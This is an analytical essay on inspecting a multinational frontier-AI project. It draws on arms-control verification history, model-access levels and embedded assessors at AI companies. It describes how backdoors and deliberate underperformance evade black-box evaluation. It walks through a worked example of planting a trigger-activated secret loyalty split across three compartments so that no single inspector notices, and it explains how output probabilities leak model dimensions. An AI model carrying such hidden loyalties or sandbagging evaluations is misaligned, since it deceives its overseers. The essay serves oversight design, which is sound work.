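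The Cold War offers closer comparisons, because the same two rivals first failed to reach agreements and later succeeded. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the numbers of long-range missiles and bombers, with inspectors on each side's territory. The Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman show from government records that American officials privately disliked the idea too, because inspectors might learn about the design of US warheads. In 1972 the two governments signed SALT I, an agreement on similar weapons that required no inspectors. Satellites had improved by then and could count missile silos and submarines more reliably than missiles, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines. A joint project might similarly have to limit chips or training operations, because overseers can count them, even if the members' concern is what the resulting models can do.

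Satellites may be only part of the reason SALT I was possible. The Soviet Union had fewer weapons in 1964, and a freeze then would have made the gap permanent. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add in *Dual Use Deception* that the Soviet military and space programmes used the same rockets and launch sites in the early 1960s. By the early 1970s military missiles stood in silos and looked quite different from space launchers, so American analysts could easily tell them apart.

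The talks on intermediate-range missiles show what a change in inspection design can achieve. In the 1980–83 round, the United States proposed inspecting any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union saw this as a licence to spy, and the CIA later advised dropping on-site inspections altogether. One Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which the Soviet Union could keep, and the two looked similar from the outside. The solution was to post inspectors at the factory gate with an X-ray sensor, which they could use to identify each departing missile without opening its canister. This was an early example of an information barrier. Both sides accepted that some violations might still go undetected, and they signed the treaty in 1987.

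A new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had taken office in between, so the sensor cannot explain the whole change. His government also reconsidered what it was protecting. In a 1986 debate on inspecting conventional forces, the head of the general staff objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised some Soviet divisions were. The political leaders overruled him. They had concluded that the military was hiding incompetence more than secrets an enemy could use. The leaders of a joint project could raise the same kind of objection, and their overseers would need someone who had seen the secrets and did not work for the project to judge whether the danger was real.

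### Technology with civilian and military uses

Vaynman and Volpe ask why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They point to two properties. One is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, which determines how much inspection a deal needs. The other is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors of a highly integrated technology are more likely to see secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. The two properties correspond roughly to the floor and the ceiling, and they give four combinations:

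| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few obstacles to a deal | Warships: deals with little or no inspection |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear fuel production: states accept intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons: almost no deals |

They tested this against 24 military technologies. In the bottom right group, which they call the dead zone, the only agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. The pattern is only suggestive, because they judged the technologies themselves and the number of cases is small.

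Nuclear technology is the encouraging case. A nuclear plant can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, and governments cannot tell which without going inside. But inspecting a power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials considering inspections in 1967 worried about industrial espionage in the nuclear field but did not mention wider military risks.

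Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because military and civilian systems look alike until someone examines their inner workings, and because AI is spreading through both armies and economies. They suggest governments might do better to regulate how states use AI than to limit who has it, though violations would then come to light only after the damage is done.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts this forecast for AI in general but not for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Developing superintelligence would probably take the largest data centres, which are visible from satellites, and the economy cannot depend on a system that does not exist yet. The paper also argues that a race would be so dangerous that neither side would want to cheat unless it expected the other to. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this means W − V is small. Reducing it from 3.5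 to 2 in the first example would lower the floor from 0.49 to 0.11.

Much depends on whether governments see the danger that way, since one that expected superintelligence to give it lasting control over its rivals would put W much higher. The physical evidence could also weaken. *The Manhattan Trap* concedes that training spread over many sites, or better algorithms, would make development harder to spot, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances that will let many data centres work as one. The argument also holds only before deployment. Once ministries, companies and armed forces depended on a joint project's models, inspectors would see much more than the project's own work.

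### When the rivals are also partners

Coe and Vaynman's model most closely matches Forethought's rule that members must get approval before training a large AI model of their own. Under this rule, every member is both builder and monitor. When Coe and Vaynman extend their model so that both states can arm and inspect, they find that no deal exists if the trade-off is too severe for either state, and that the surplus must cover both states' temptations at once. They do not prove anything about nine founders, but a larger membership would presumably mean more temptations to cover and more governments able to misuse what inspectors learn.

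The match is less close inside the project's own facilities. The members own the weights and the algorithmic insights together, so a founder whose inspector reads a training recipe takes nothing that belongs to someone else. The harm comes if that founder gives the recipe to a national laboratory, or leaves and uses it to compete with the project. The risk depends on how well each member would do alone after seeing everything, and a member with its own chips and researchers would do best.

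The host state is the hardest member to deter, because the others may have little power to punish it. Suppose that in the first example the builder is a host state that could carry on alone after being caught, and that this raises V from 3 to 3.5. S then falls to 0.5 and W − V to 3. The floor rises from 0.49 to 0.97, so the other members would need to detect almost every attempt. Kill switches and divided weights lower V, so they can partly make up for limited inspection, but only if the host state cannot disable the switches or reassemble the weights.

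Voting also changes the problem. In the model, the inspected state decides how much to reveal, and the monitor can refuse the deal if that is too little. Under Forethought's plan, the United States might be able to set the terms of inspection with its own majority. Members can also use what they learn to outvote each other. For example, a founder that learned from an inspection how badly a partner needed early access to a model could trade that access for the partner's vote. Because this is easier than fighting a war or starting an arms race, members can safely allow less inspection than in the model.

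### Secrets kept in the same place

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be most severe where the thing being inspected is close to other secrets, as it was in Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the missile factory. They use the same reasoning to explain why the nuclear agreement between Iran and the United States provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for weapons. Inspectors at those bases could have gathered information for a future attack.

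If a host state's armed forces ran their AI models in the same data centre as the joint project's training, an inspector who counted chips or read logs might learn how much computing the military used and when. The host state would then have a legitimate reason to keep inspectors out, which it could also use as an excuse if it was hiding something else. *The Manhattan Trap* therefore suggests keeping the clusters that train the most advanced models apart from computers that run AI for the military. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would confine inspections to the largest clusters and design them to protect trade secrets.

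*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities were, and argues that with enough preparation the secrecy concerns about AI chips could become equally manageable. The joint project could have its own buildings, power supply and network, with no military or intelligence customers. The host state would then have to buy separate computers for its armed forces and could not lend them the project's idle chips.

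Separation also creates places where inspectors don't go. A host state that wanted to train a secret model could do it in the military data centre next door. The other members would need a way to check that the military site was too small for this, or that too few chips had gone there. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips from the factory onwards, which would let members count the military's chips without seeing what they were used for.

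Moving the armed forces elsewhere does not protect the project's own methods. The project could keep electricity readings and chip counts in a separate system, so an overseer could check the size of a training run without opening the training log. Evidence about a run's purpose or a secret loyalty would still be in the same records as the training recipe.

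## Cleared inspectors and embedded assessors

A joint project could let a few cleared inspectors read the records that contain its secrets. Cleared inspectors are outsiders who have passed security vetting and promised to keep most of what they learn confidential. Their usefulness depends on who vets them, what they may see and take away, and who can delete lines from their reports. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have worked under such rules for decades. In autumn 2026, two American AI companies began admitting evaluators under their own rules.

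### Centrifuge halls and chemical plants

Uranium enrichment plants use centrifuges, linked by pipes into cascades, to raise the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power stations need fuel with no more than about 5 percent of this isotope, while a bomb needs about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can make either, depending partly on how the operator connects them, so an inspector who wants to rule out bomb material has to see the pipework. But the centrifuge design is a closely guarded secret, as useful to a state that wants a bomb as to a commercial rival. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them to make material for nuclear weapons.

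In the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which ended in 1983, Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany agreed on a compromise with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and its European counterpart, Euratom, for inspecting uranium enrichment plants. Inspectors do most of their work outside the cascade hall, which holds the centrifuges, and measure the uranium that enters and leaves. A limited number of times a year, typically four to twelve, they may also ask without warning to enter the hall, and the operator must admit them within two hours. Inside, they follow an agreed route, look at the pipework, check seals and take radiation measurements that indicate the level of enrichment, while the centrifuges stay closed in their casings.

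Two hours gives the operator time to cover sensitive equipment, while rearranging a cascade would take much longer. More frequent visits also make inspectors more likely to be present during misuse. If an operator misuses a cascade for three months and visits fall at random, inspectors have about a 97 percent chance of arriving at least once during those months with 12 visits a year, and about a 68 percent chance with four.

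The compromise works because the evidence of cheating is in the pipes and the uranium, while the main secret is inside the casings. It covers only halls the state has declared, so inspectors would not find a secret plant elsewhere.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows inspections of undeclared sites. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and can keep the inspectors outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after that.

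Once inspectors are inside, the inspected state may use what the convention calls managed access. It can remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, and restrict chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. It can also limit inspectors to a certain number of buildings, which they choose, and in exceptional cases admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. A state that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way.

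The inspected state can ask the inspectorate to leave confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons out of the final report, but the inspectorate can refuse. The report must also include an assessment of how much access and cooperation the inspectors received, so a state that keeps them from seeing a piece of equipment cannot hide that it restricted their access.

No member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so these rules went untested in that time. US law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and bars inspectors from having American samples analysed abroad. A delay of 108 hours would do even more harm at an AI project, because an engineer can delete a training file in seconds, while chemical weapons leave traces that are hard to remove in a few days. Inspectors who had to wait at the gate would need logs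 that nobody inside could alter unnoticed.

### Three levels of access to a model

No test can detect a dangerous ability or disposition in an AI model the way a chemical test can detect a listed nerve agent, so evaluators combine several methods, some of which need access to the model's internals. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort this access into three levels. They wanted to clarify what counts as "appropriate" access, which the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for but does not define.

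| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can find | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Questions and answers; the model's reasoning text; versions without safety training or filters; basic facts about data and safeguards | Obvious dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Harmful answers from the unprotected versions |
| AL2 (grey-box) | AL1 plus the probability of each possible output, retraining on the evaluator's own data, and the developer's test methods | Suppressed abilities; a firmer upper limit on what the model can do | Clues to the model's size and design; ways around its safeguards |
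| AL3 (white-box) | AL2 plus the model's internal states, wider freedom to retrain it, a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | Hidden behaviour that questions alone miss; deliberate underperformance | Methods for preparing data; possibly some of the weights |

AL1 would leave a large gap in a joint project. Evaluators can try only a tiny share of possible questions, and Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. A secret loyalty, for example, could affect the model's advice only when a certain ministry is asking, and an evaluator who never poses as that ministry would miss it.

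At AL2, an evaluator can learn secrets from the harmless-looking scores a model gives every word in its vocabulary before choosing the next one. The model calculates these scores from a shorter list of internal numbers, and developers often keep the length of that list secret. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 words and the list has 8,000 numbers. Each answer gives the evaluator 100,000 scores, but after about 8,000 answers, every new set of scores is a combination of earlier ones. An evaluator who notices where this happens learns the length of the list, which helps a rival work out how the developer built the model. With AL3 access, a dishonest evaluator might recover some of the model's parameters.

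Developers can reduce these risks by having evaluators work on site, in secure enclaves or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues also recommend confidentiality agreements, escorts, accounts that expire and records of every file an evaluator opens. They conclude that companies could offer AL2 now without much danger. These measures would probably stop a professional evaluator from passing secrets to a competitor, but would be less effective against someone already recruited by a foreign intelligence service. Evaluators will also remember what they learned, and Charnock and colleagues warn that people who assess several companies may carry know-how from one to another.

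Evaluators also need time. Under the European code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week before its release in 2025. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a company's closed model.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Even AL3 would not show an overseer who gives the orders or whether staff follow the project's rules. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), therefore includes inspections of developers themselves, with interviews, audits of documents and training records, and possibly reviews of code. It suggests that inspectors regularly talk with staff in person, because a determined violator might block other ways for staff to contact them.

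An embedded assessor is an independent evaluator who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that tests of a finished model come too late because a model can cause harm while only the developer's staff are using it. Many risks also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

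Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to such access in September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named the first team in October, from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators would read the unpublished material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

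EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six METR employees equipment and office space. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), describes the terms in more detail. The METR team has roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

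In November, OpenAI signed up four organisations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that their access falls short of the promise.

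Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in unusual detail. Starting in early December, Transluce staff have six weeks to examine selected tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. They can query a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves each team member and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

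Transluce controls the text of its report, although OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of non-public information. Under the agreement, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. Outsiders may most need to hear about these models, since OpenAI's staff can use them long before the public can. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

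Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer assignment, in which six people spend four months at OpenAI to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will examine training, testing and internal use, and assess whether monitors could detect the relevant reasoning. OpenAI has agreed to let them explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work.

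All these arrangements depend on the companies' consent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has there, and that METR has too few people for the job. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei compared embedded assessors to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but those supervisors have legal authority. A joint project could give its inspectors similar authority by writing their access into the founding treaty, so that management could not withdraw it.

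### What METR could not publish

METR had already begun a separate study at Anthropic in August. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team reviewed data on performance, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they also saw forecasts of how a future model would perform. A rival laboratory would want most of this material.

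METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but it opens by explaining that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it had described three weeks before publication. It said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, say when they depended on redacted evidence, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

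Readers therefore know that hidden evidence exists and that it matters, but they can't judge METR's interpretation of it, and METR says much of it could plausibly mean several things. The public part leaves wide uncertainty. According to Lorica, the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and is 1.4 times if the data include models from other companies.

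Earlier disputes over redaction were smaller. In March 2026 Anthropic withheld five passages from a METR review of another risk report, and METR agreed that publishing them would have done the company some harm and given the public little information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), based on access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the text notes.

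Secrecy can also weaken the assessment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that the science of keeping AI under control is too young for the public to rely on private expert judgement. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape control, so people with different views need to see the evidence and debate it. Cotra has also described how secrecy affected work on the Frontier Risk Report.

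METR had to write its questions in advance and show that each was clearly connected to the risk that models would act against their developers' intentions. It could ask about particular worries but could not make open requests, such as asking a company to describe in detail how it trains its models. Company lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers. For months, only a very small group at METR could see everything the companies had disclosed and discuss it. In one exercise the group was a single employee, who spent three weeks trying not to give anything away in meetings with a manager. Once the companies finished their redactions and the group could talk to more colleagues, those colleagues raised many points that nobody had considered.

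If a joint project cleared six inspectors and forbade them to consult anyone else, they might have no specialist in the part of training where the problem lay. The project's members could let inspectors consult a larger panel of cleared experts, though each expert would be one more person who might leak secrets.

Even so, experts with access to private material can produce findings that outsiders can use. METR (2026) examined an Anthropic argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the argument inadequate, partly because Anthropic relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no", but accepted the conclusion because other evidence supported it.

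METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, disagreed with the company more directly. METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but judged it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR was able to publish that disagreement even though Anthropic had redaction rights.

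### The risk that each extra reader adds

Suppose each cleared person has a probability *p* of being a spy in a given year, and these probabilities are independent. Among *n* people, the chance of at least one spy is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 0.1 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance is 4.9 percent with 50 people and 39 percent with 500. Over five years, the chance with 50 people rises to about 22 percent, if the years are also independent.

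The risk from inspectors depends on how much they can see as well as how many there are. If inspectors are as likely to be spies as employees are, adding 50 of them to a staff of 500 raises the chance of at least one spy only from 39 to 42 percent. But suppose the employees are divided equally among ten compartments and each sees only one, while every inspector sees all ten. A spy among the inspectors could then steal ten times as much as a spy among the employees, so on average the 50 inspectors would put as much at risk as the 500 employees. Giving each inspector access to fewer compartments would reduce that risk, but it would also make it harder for any of them to notice a fault that involved several.

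Uneven vetting can matter even more than the number of inspectors. Suppose the nine founders in Forethought's plan each send six inspectors. If each of the 54 has a 0.1 percent chance of being a spy, the chance that at least one is a spy is about 5 percent. If one founder's weak vetting raises the chance to 2 percent for each of its six inspectors, the overall chance rises to nearly 16 percent.

These sums include only people who work for outsiders. Inspectors nominated by a member government may see nothing wrong with briefing that government's intelligence service, and the government is unlikely to reject them for it. The members could reduce this risk by having the project's oversight body employ the inspectors on long contracts, much as a UN panel recommended after the abuses in Iraq. They could also restrict which jobs the inspectors can take afterwards. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors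 include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which matter especially for METR because it works with both companies.

Assessors' own systems are another target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither attack reached sensitive information, but it regarded both as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI both supply assessors with equipment, which can keep secrets off outside systems. But whoever controls a laptop could also read the draft report on it. In a joint project, the oversight body could supply the machines and the project could check them for wireless devices and unauthorised software.

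### Who may refuse an inspector

International inspectorates usually let a state reject individual inspectors, but limit when it can do so. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state receives a list of names and has 30 days to object. Once it receives notice of an inspection, it can't remove anyone it has already accepted. The team for a challenge inspection may not include nationals of the state that requested the inspection or the state being inspected.

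The IAEA also lets states object to individual inspectors. Its board can take up repeated refusals that obstruct inspections, but this is a weak restraint. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the agency's most experienced inspectors in the country, about a third of the core group. The agency condemned the decision but could not send the inspectors back.

A joint project's secrets belong to all its members, so each may want a say over everyone else's inspectors. Suppose there are 54 nominees and each of the eight other founders independently rejects 20 percent of any founder's nominees. Only 0.8<sup>8</sup>, or 17 percent, would get through, which is about nine people. If only the host state could reject the other founders' nominees, about 44 would remain, but the host could exclude the experts it feared most. Under Forethought's plan, the United States might also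 be able to settle every case with its own majority.

The members could instead let each government reject a small number of nominated inspectors without explanation, before they took up their posts. The nominating government would then propose replacements. A government that wanted to reject more people would have to show its evidence to a panel drawn from several members. Intelligence services dislike revealing how they know that someone is a spy, so the panel might sometimes have to decide on incomplete evidence. But a host state that had to justify most of its rejections could not easily exclude, for example, every specialist in secret loyalties.

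The same panel could handle security clearances. If the host state's agency alone granted and withdrew them, it could remove an inspector halfway through an awkward inquiry. The panel could require the agency to let an accepted inspector finish the current inquiry, unless the agency produced evidence of espionage.

### A breach the inspector may not describe

Some breaches are easy to report without revealing much. If the members capped a training run at 10<sup>27</sup> operations and the run used three times as many, an inspector could report that it exceeded the limit. The report need not mention the data, the settings or even the exact size of the run.

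A secret loyalty is harder to report. Suppose an inspector finds training examples that teach the model to favour the host state's government in a dispute. To convince the other members, the inspector may have to show the examples and explain how the developers mixed them into the training data. The host state could call this an algorithmic insight and redact it. If the members then received only the inspector's word and the host's denial, they would be in the same position as readers of METR's November assessment, except that the host state would be both making the redactions and under suspicion.

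The members could prevent the worst outcome by agreeing in advance on a few findings that nobody may redact. For each claim the project makes about itself, the inspector would report one of four findings: the project complied, it did not comply, the evidence was inconclusive, or someone refused access. A spy would learn little from these findings about how to build a model. They would be most useful where the members had defined a breach precisely, as they can for the size of a training run. Inspectors looking for a secret loyalty may honestly disagree about whether a pattern in the model's answers shows favouritism, so the members would still need a way to examine the evidence.

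A guaranteed reporting line can provide one. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside the company's management will see the material withheld from the public. But that board is part of the organisation under assessment. The equivalent arrangement in Forethought's project would send the findings to a board where the United States held most of the votes. To protect the smaller founders, an inspector would need the right to send the full report to a cleared official in each member government on the same day, without permission from the board or the host state. Cleared legislators might receive it too.

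A report is easier to steal if it goes to nine capitals than if it stays inside the project, so officials could read it in a secure room at their government's mission to the project and leave without a copy. The inspectors could also delay any public statement about weak security until the project had repaired the fault or a fixed period had passed, because an attacker could learn when to strike from even a one-word verdict that the protection had failed. The inspectors would still tell member governments immediately, because those governments' data and money would be at risk.

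An independent body also needs to decide what is redacted from the public version. Anthropic can require redactions, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention the inspected state proposes changes and the inspectorate decides whether to accept them. A joint project could adopt the Convention's rule and require anyone seeking a redaction to say what harm publication would cause. The inspectors could also set an expiry date for each redaction. A training method that had to stay secret in the year of an inspection might be safe to publish two years later, along with the evidence about how the project had used it.

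## Compartments in jointly run secret projects

A joint project could limit how much any one inspector can leak by confining each to a single compartment. It would then need another way to find faults that can be recognised only by looking at several compartments together. The wartime atomic bomb project and the European enrichment company Urenco both had to share secrets among partner governments, and spies stole secrets from both.

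### From discretion to separate buildings

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give compartments two purposes. A single break-in should yield only part of an organisation's methods, and very few people should know all of them. Each organisation decides where to draw the lines. It might separate new model designs from data processing, for example, or research prototypes from the systems customers use. RAND's security levels differ in how firmly the organisation enforces those lines, starting at level 2:

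| Level | What separates the compartments | What an attacker gains by breaking into one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Managers' judgement about who needs to know | That team's files and anything colleagues have shared with it |
| 3 | Codewords, lists of approved people, separate secrecy agreements, and software that blocks and logs access | One compartment's files, plus edited summaries from others |
| 4 | A different set of encryption keys for each compartment, and two-person approval for transfers | The same, even with full control of the compartment's servers |
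| 5 | Separate buildings, networks, suppliers and staff | One compartment, and no digital route to the next |

The codewords at level 3 are deliberately meaningless. RAND's fictional company calls its training-methods team ALPINE and its data team SUMMIT. At level 4, software also tags any document that draws on another compartment's material, and the restrictions still apply when that material appears in later drafts. At level 5, staff in a top compartment work in no other, and anyone who transfers goes through a formal review and sometimes a cooling-off period. A foreign service that wants everything must recruit someone in each compartment, so its task gets harder as the number of compartments grows.

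The level 5 rule is meant to prevent anyone from having the broad access that an overseer would need to judge the whole project. The lower levels cause problems too. At level 3, monitoring software treats a pattern of requests to many compartments as a possible sign of spying, and a conscientious inspector would make the same kind of requests. At level 4, independent assessors examine every compartment, but they look for ways through its boundary, so they could approve the boundaries around a model with a secret loyalty without learning about the loyalty.

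### Three inspectors who find nothing

Suppose officials of the host state want the project's model to take their side whenever a partner government asks for advice about a dispute with them. A few people in the project help them by splitting the work across three compartments, each with its own inspector.

- **Training data.** The first inspector finds 20,000 example conversations in which governments ask about disputes. Half the answers support the host state and half support its partners. Every conversation starts with the same short label, which staff describe as a mark for official correspondence. The collection looks balanced.
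- **Training code.** The second inspector sees that the program uses batch 41 of the data twenty times and batch 42 once. Developers often repeat their best material, and the code identifies batches only by number.
- **Deployment.** The third inspector sees that the software adds a short label to every request from a partner government. Staff say it helps with record-keeping.

Batch 41 contains the 10,000 conversations that favour the host state, and batch 42 contains the 10,000 that favour its partners. After the repetitions, the model has trained on 200,000 examples that favour the host and 10,000 that favour its partners, so about 95 percent of the labelled examples favour the host. When the model is in use, the label triggers the behaviour the model learned from those examples. An evaluator who tested the model without the label might well find it neutral.

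All three inspectors could honestly report that they had found nothing wrong, and most of the engineers could be innocent too. To discover the loyalty, somebody has to know what batch 41 contains, how often the program repeats it and whose requests carry the label.

### Combining what the inspectors know

The members could keep one overseer in each compartment and have them all report to a joint board. This exposes the least information, because a spy among the overseers would see only one compartment. But in the example, the board would receive three reassuring reports. It would do better if each overseer also had to list everything that passes between compartments, including batch numbers and labels, since the scheme depends on those links. The lists would reveal little about how to train a model, but following them up would reveal more. If the board did that regularly, a spy there could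 collect everything.

The board would also need the expertise to interpret the lists and the power to act on them. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a board of technical experts with binding authority over an American government project. Developers would have to present a structured argument that continuing is safe, and get a supermajority of the board to agree, before training starts, after its first stage, before staff use the model, and before it gets new permissions. A joint board with that power could refuse to release the model until someone had explained the label.

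A very small group cleared for everything could find the loyalty directly, but four people cannot read all the data and code of a frontier project. They would also expose more secrets to spies. If each overseer again has a 0.1 percent chance of being a spy in a given year, three overseers who each see a third of the secrets expose an average of 0.1 percent of the secrets each year. Four people who see everything expose an average of 0.4 percent, and any spy among them could take it all. If each of Forethought's nine founders insisted on a place in the group, the average would rise to 0.9 percent.

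Inspectors could also rotate, for example by moving to a new compartment every six months. RAND's level 4 includes rotation of sensitive jobs because a successor may notice misuse, and rotating inspectors could also expose one who was careless or had taken a bribe. Rotation is less useful for finding a scheme spread over several compartments. An inspector who started with the data in January would not reach deployment until the following January, when the project might be using a different model with different batch numbers. Cooling-off periods would add to the delay. Meanwhile, the security benefit of compartments would shrink, because within 18 months every inspector would have worked in all three and would remember much of what they saw.

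The best arrangement probably combines compartment overseers with a small group. The overseers would check the details and list the links, while the group could follow any link into every compartment without permanent access to the rest of their contents. In the example, the group would need to read batch 41, a few lines of code and the rule for adding the label. It could still miss a scheme if the conspirators kept a link off the lists.

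### The Quebec Agreement and Klaus Fuchs

Britain and the United States adopted a similar combination in 1943. The Manhattan Project was formally a joint effort with Britain and Canada, although the United States supplied most of the money and labour. In December 1942 James Conant, a scientific leader of the American programme, argued for excluding the British from most of it. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) recounts that Conant thought sharing was justified only where it helped to win the war, and expected secrecy to be easier without the British. He also warned that it would be hard to share research while restricting engineering, because the line between them was "nebulous" and the same people often worked on both.

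The exchange of information had already shrunk to a few topics when President Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, settled the dispute the following August. Their agreement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), set up a committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian to keep the whole project under review. It created three grades of access:

- Committee members and their immediate technical advisers would exchange information on every part of the project.
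- Scientists would exchange information fully with those working on the same part.
- For the design, construction and operation of large plants, the committee would approve special arrangements case by case.

The third rule let General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, keep withholding information. The historian Robert Norris, in a comment on Wellerstein's article, describes how Groves used it to control what the British received. The British had reason to expect this. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official American history from the National Counterintelligence Center, says they had found even before the agreement that the Americans used compartments as a "convenient excuse" for withholding information.

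Even so, the British learned a great deal under the agreement. Groves gave them a copy of the progress report he had just sent to Roosevelt. Until then, secrecy had hidden even the size of the project from them, though their government was a partner. Drawing on Britain's official history, Fakley writes in *The British Mission* that the scale of the American effort staggered them. Its estimated cost had already passed a billion dollars, while Britain was spending about half a million pounds that year.

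Nineteen scientists of the British mission went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Fakley reports that they joined existing groups and that six came to lead joint groups, but that the groups that prepared plutonium and studied its chemistry and metallurgy stayed closed to them. The Americans also kept them almost entirely out of Hanford, the site of the plutonium plant. Wellerstein notes that they still learned much about plutonium through their work at Los Alamos. As Conant had expected, the restrictions were hard to maintain once British and American scientists were working on the same weapon.

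One of the nineteen was Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had become a British citizen in 1942. At Los Alamos he learned a substantial part of the technical knowledge behind the bomb and passed it to the Soviet Union. Compartments may have limited what he could tell Moscow about the plants, but his own work gave him access to the weapon's design. In an extract from his 1950 confession, published in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he says he at first meant only to tell the Russians that work on a bomb was under way, which no compartment could have kept from him.

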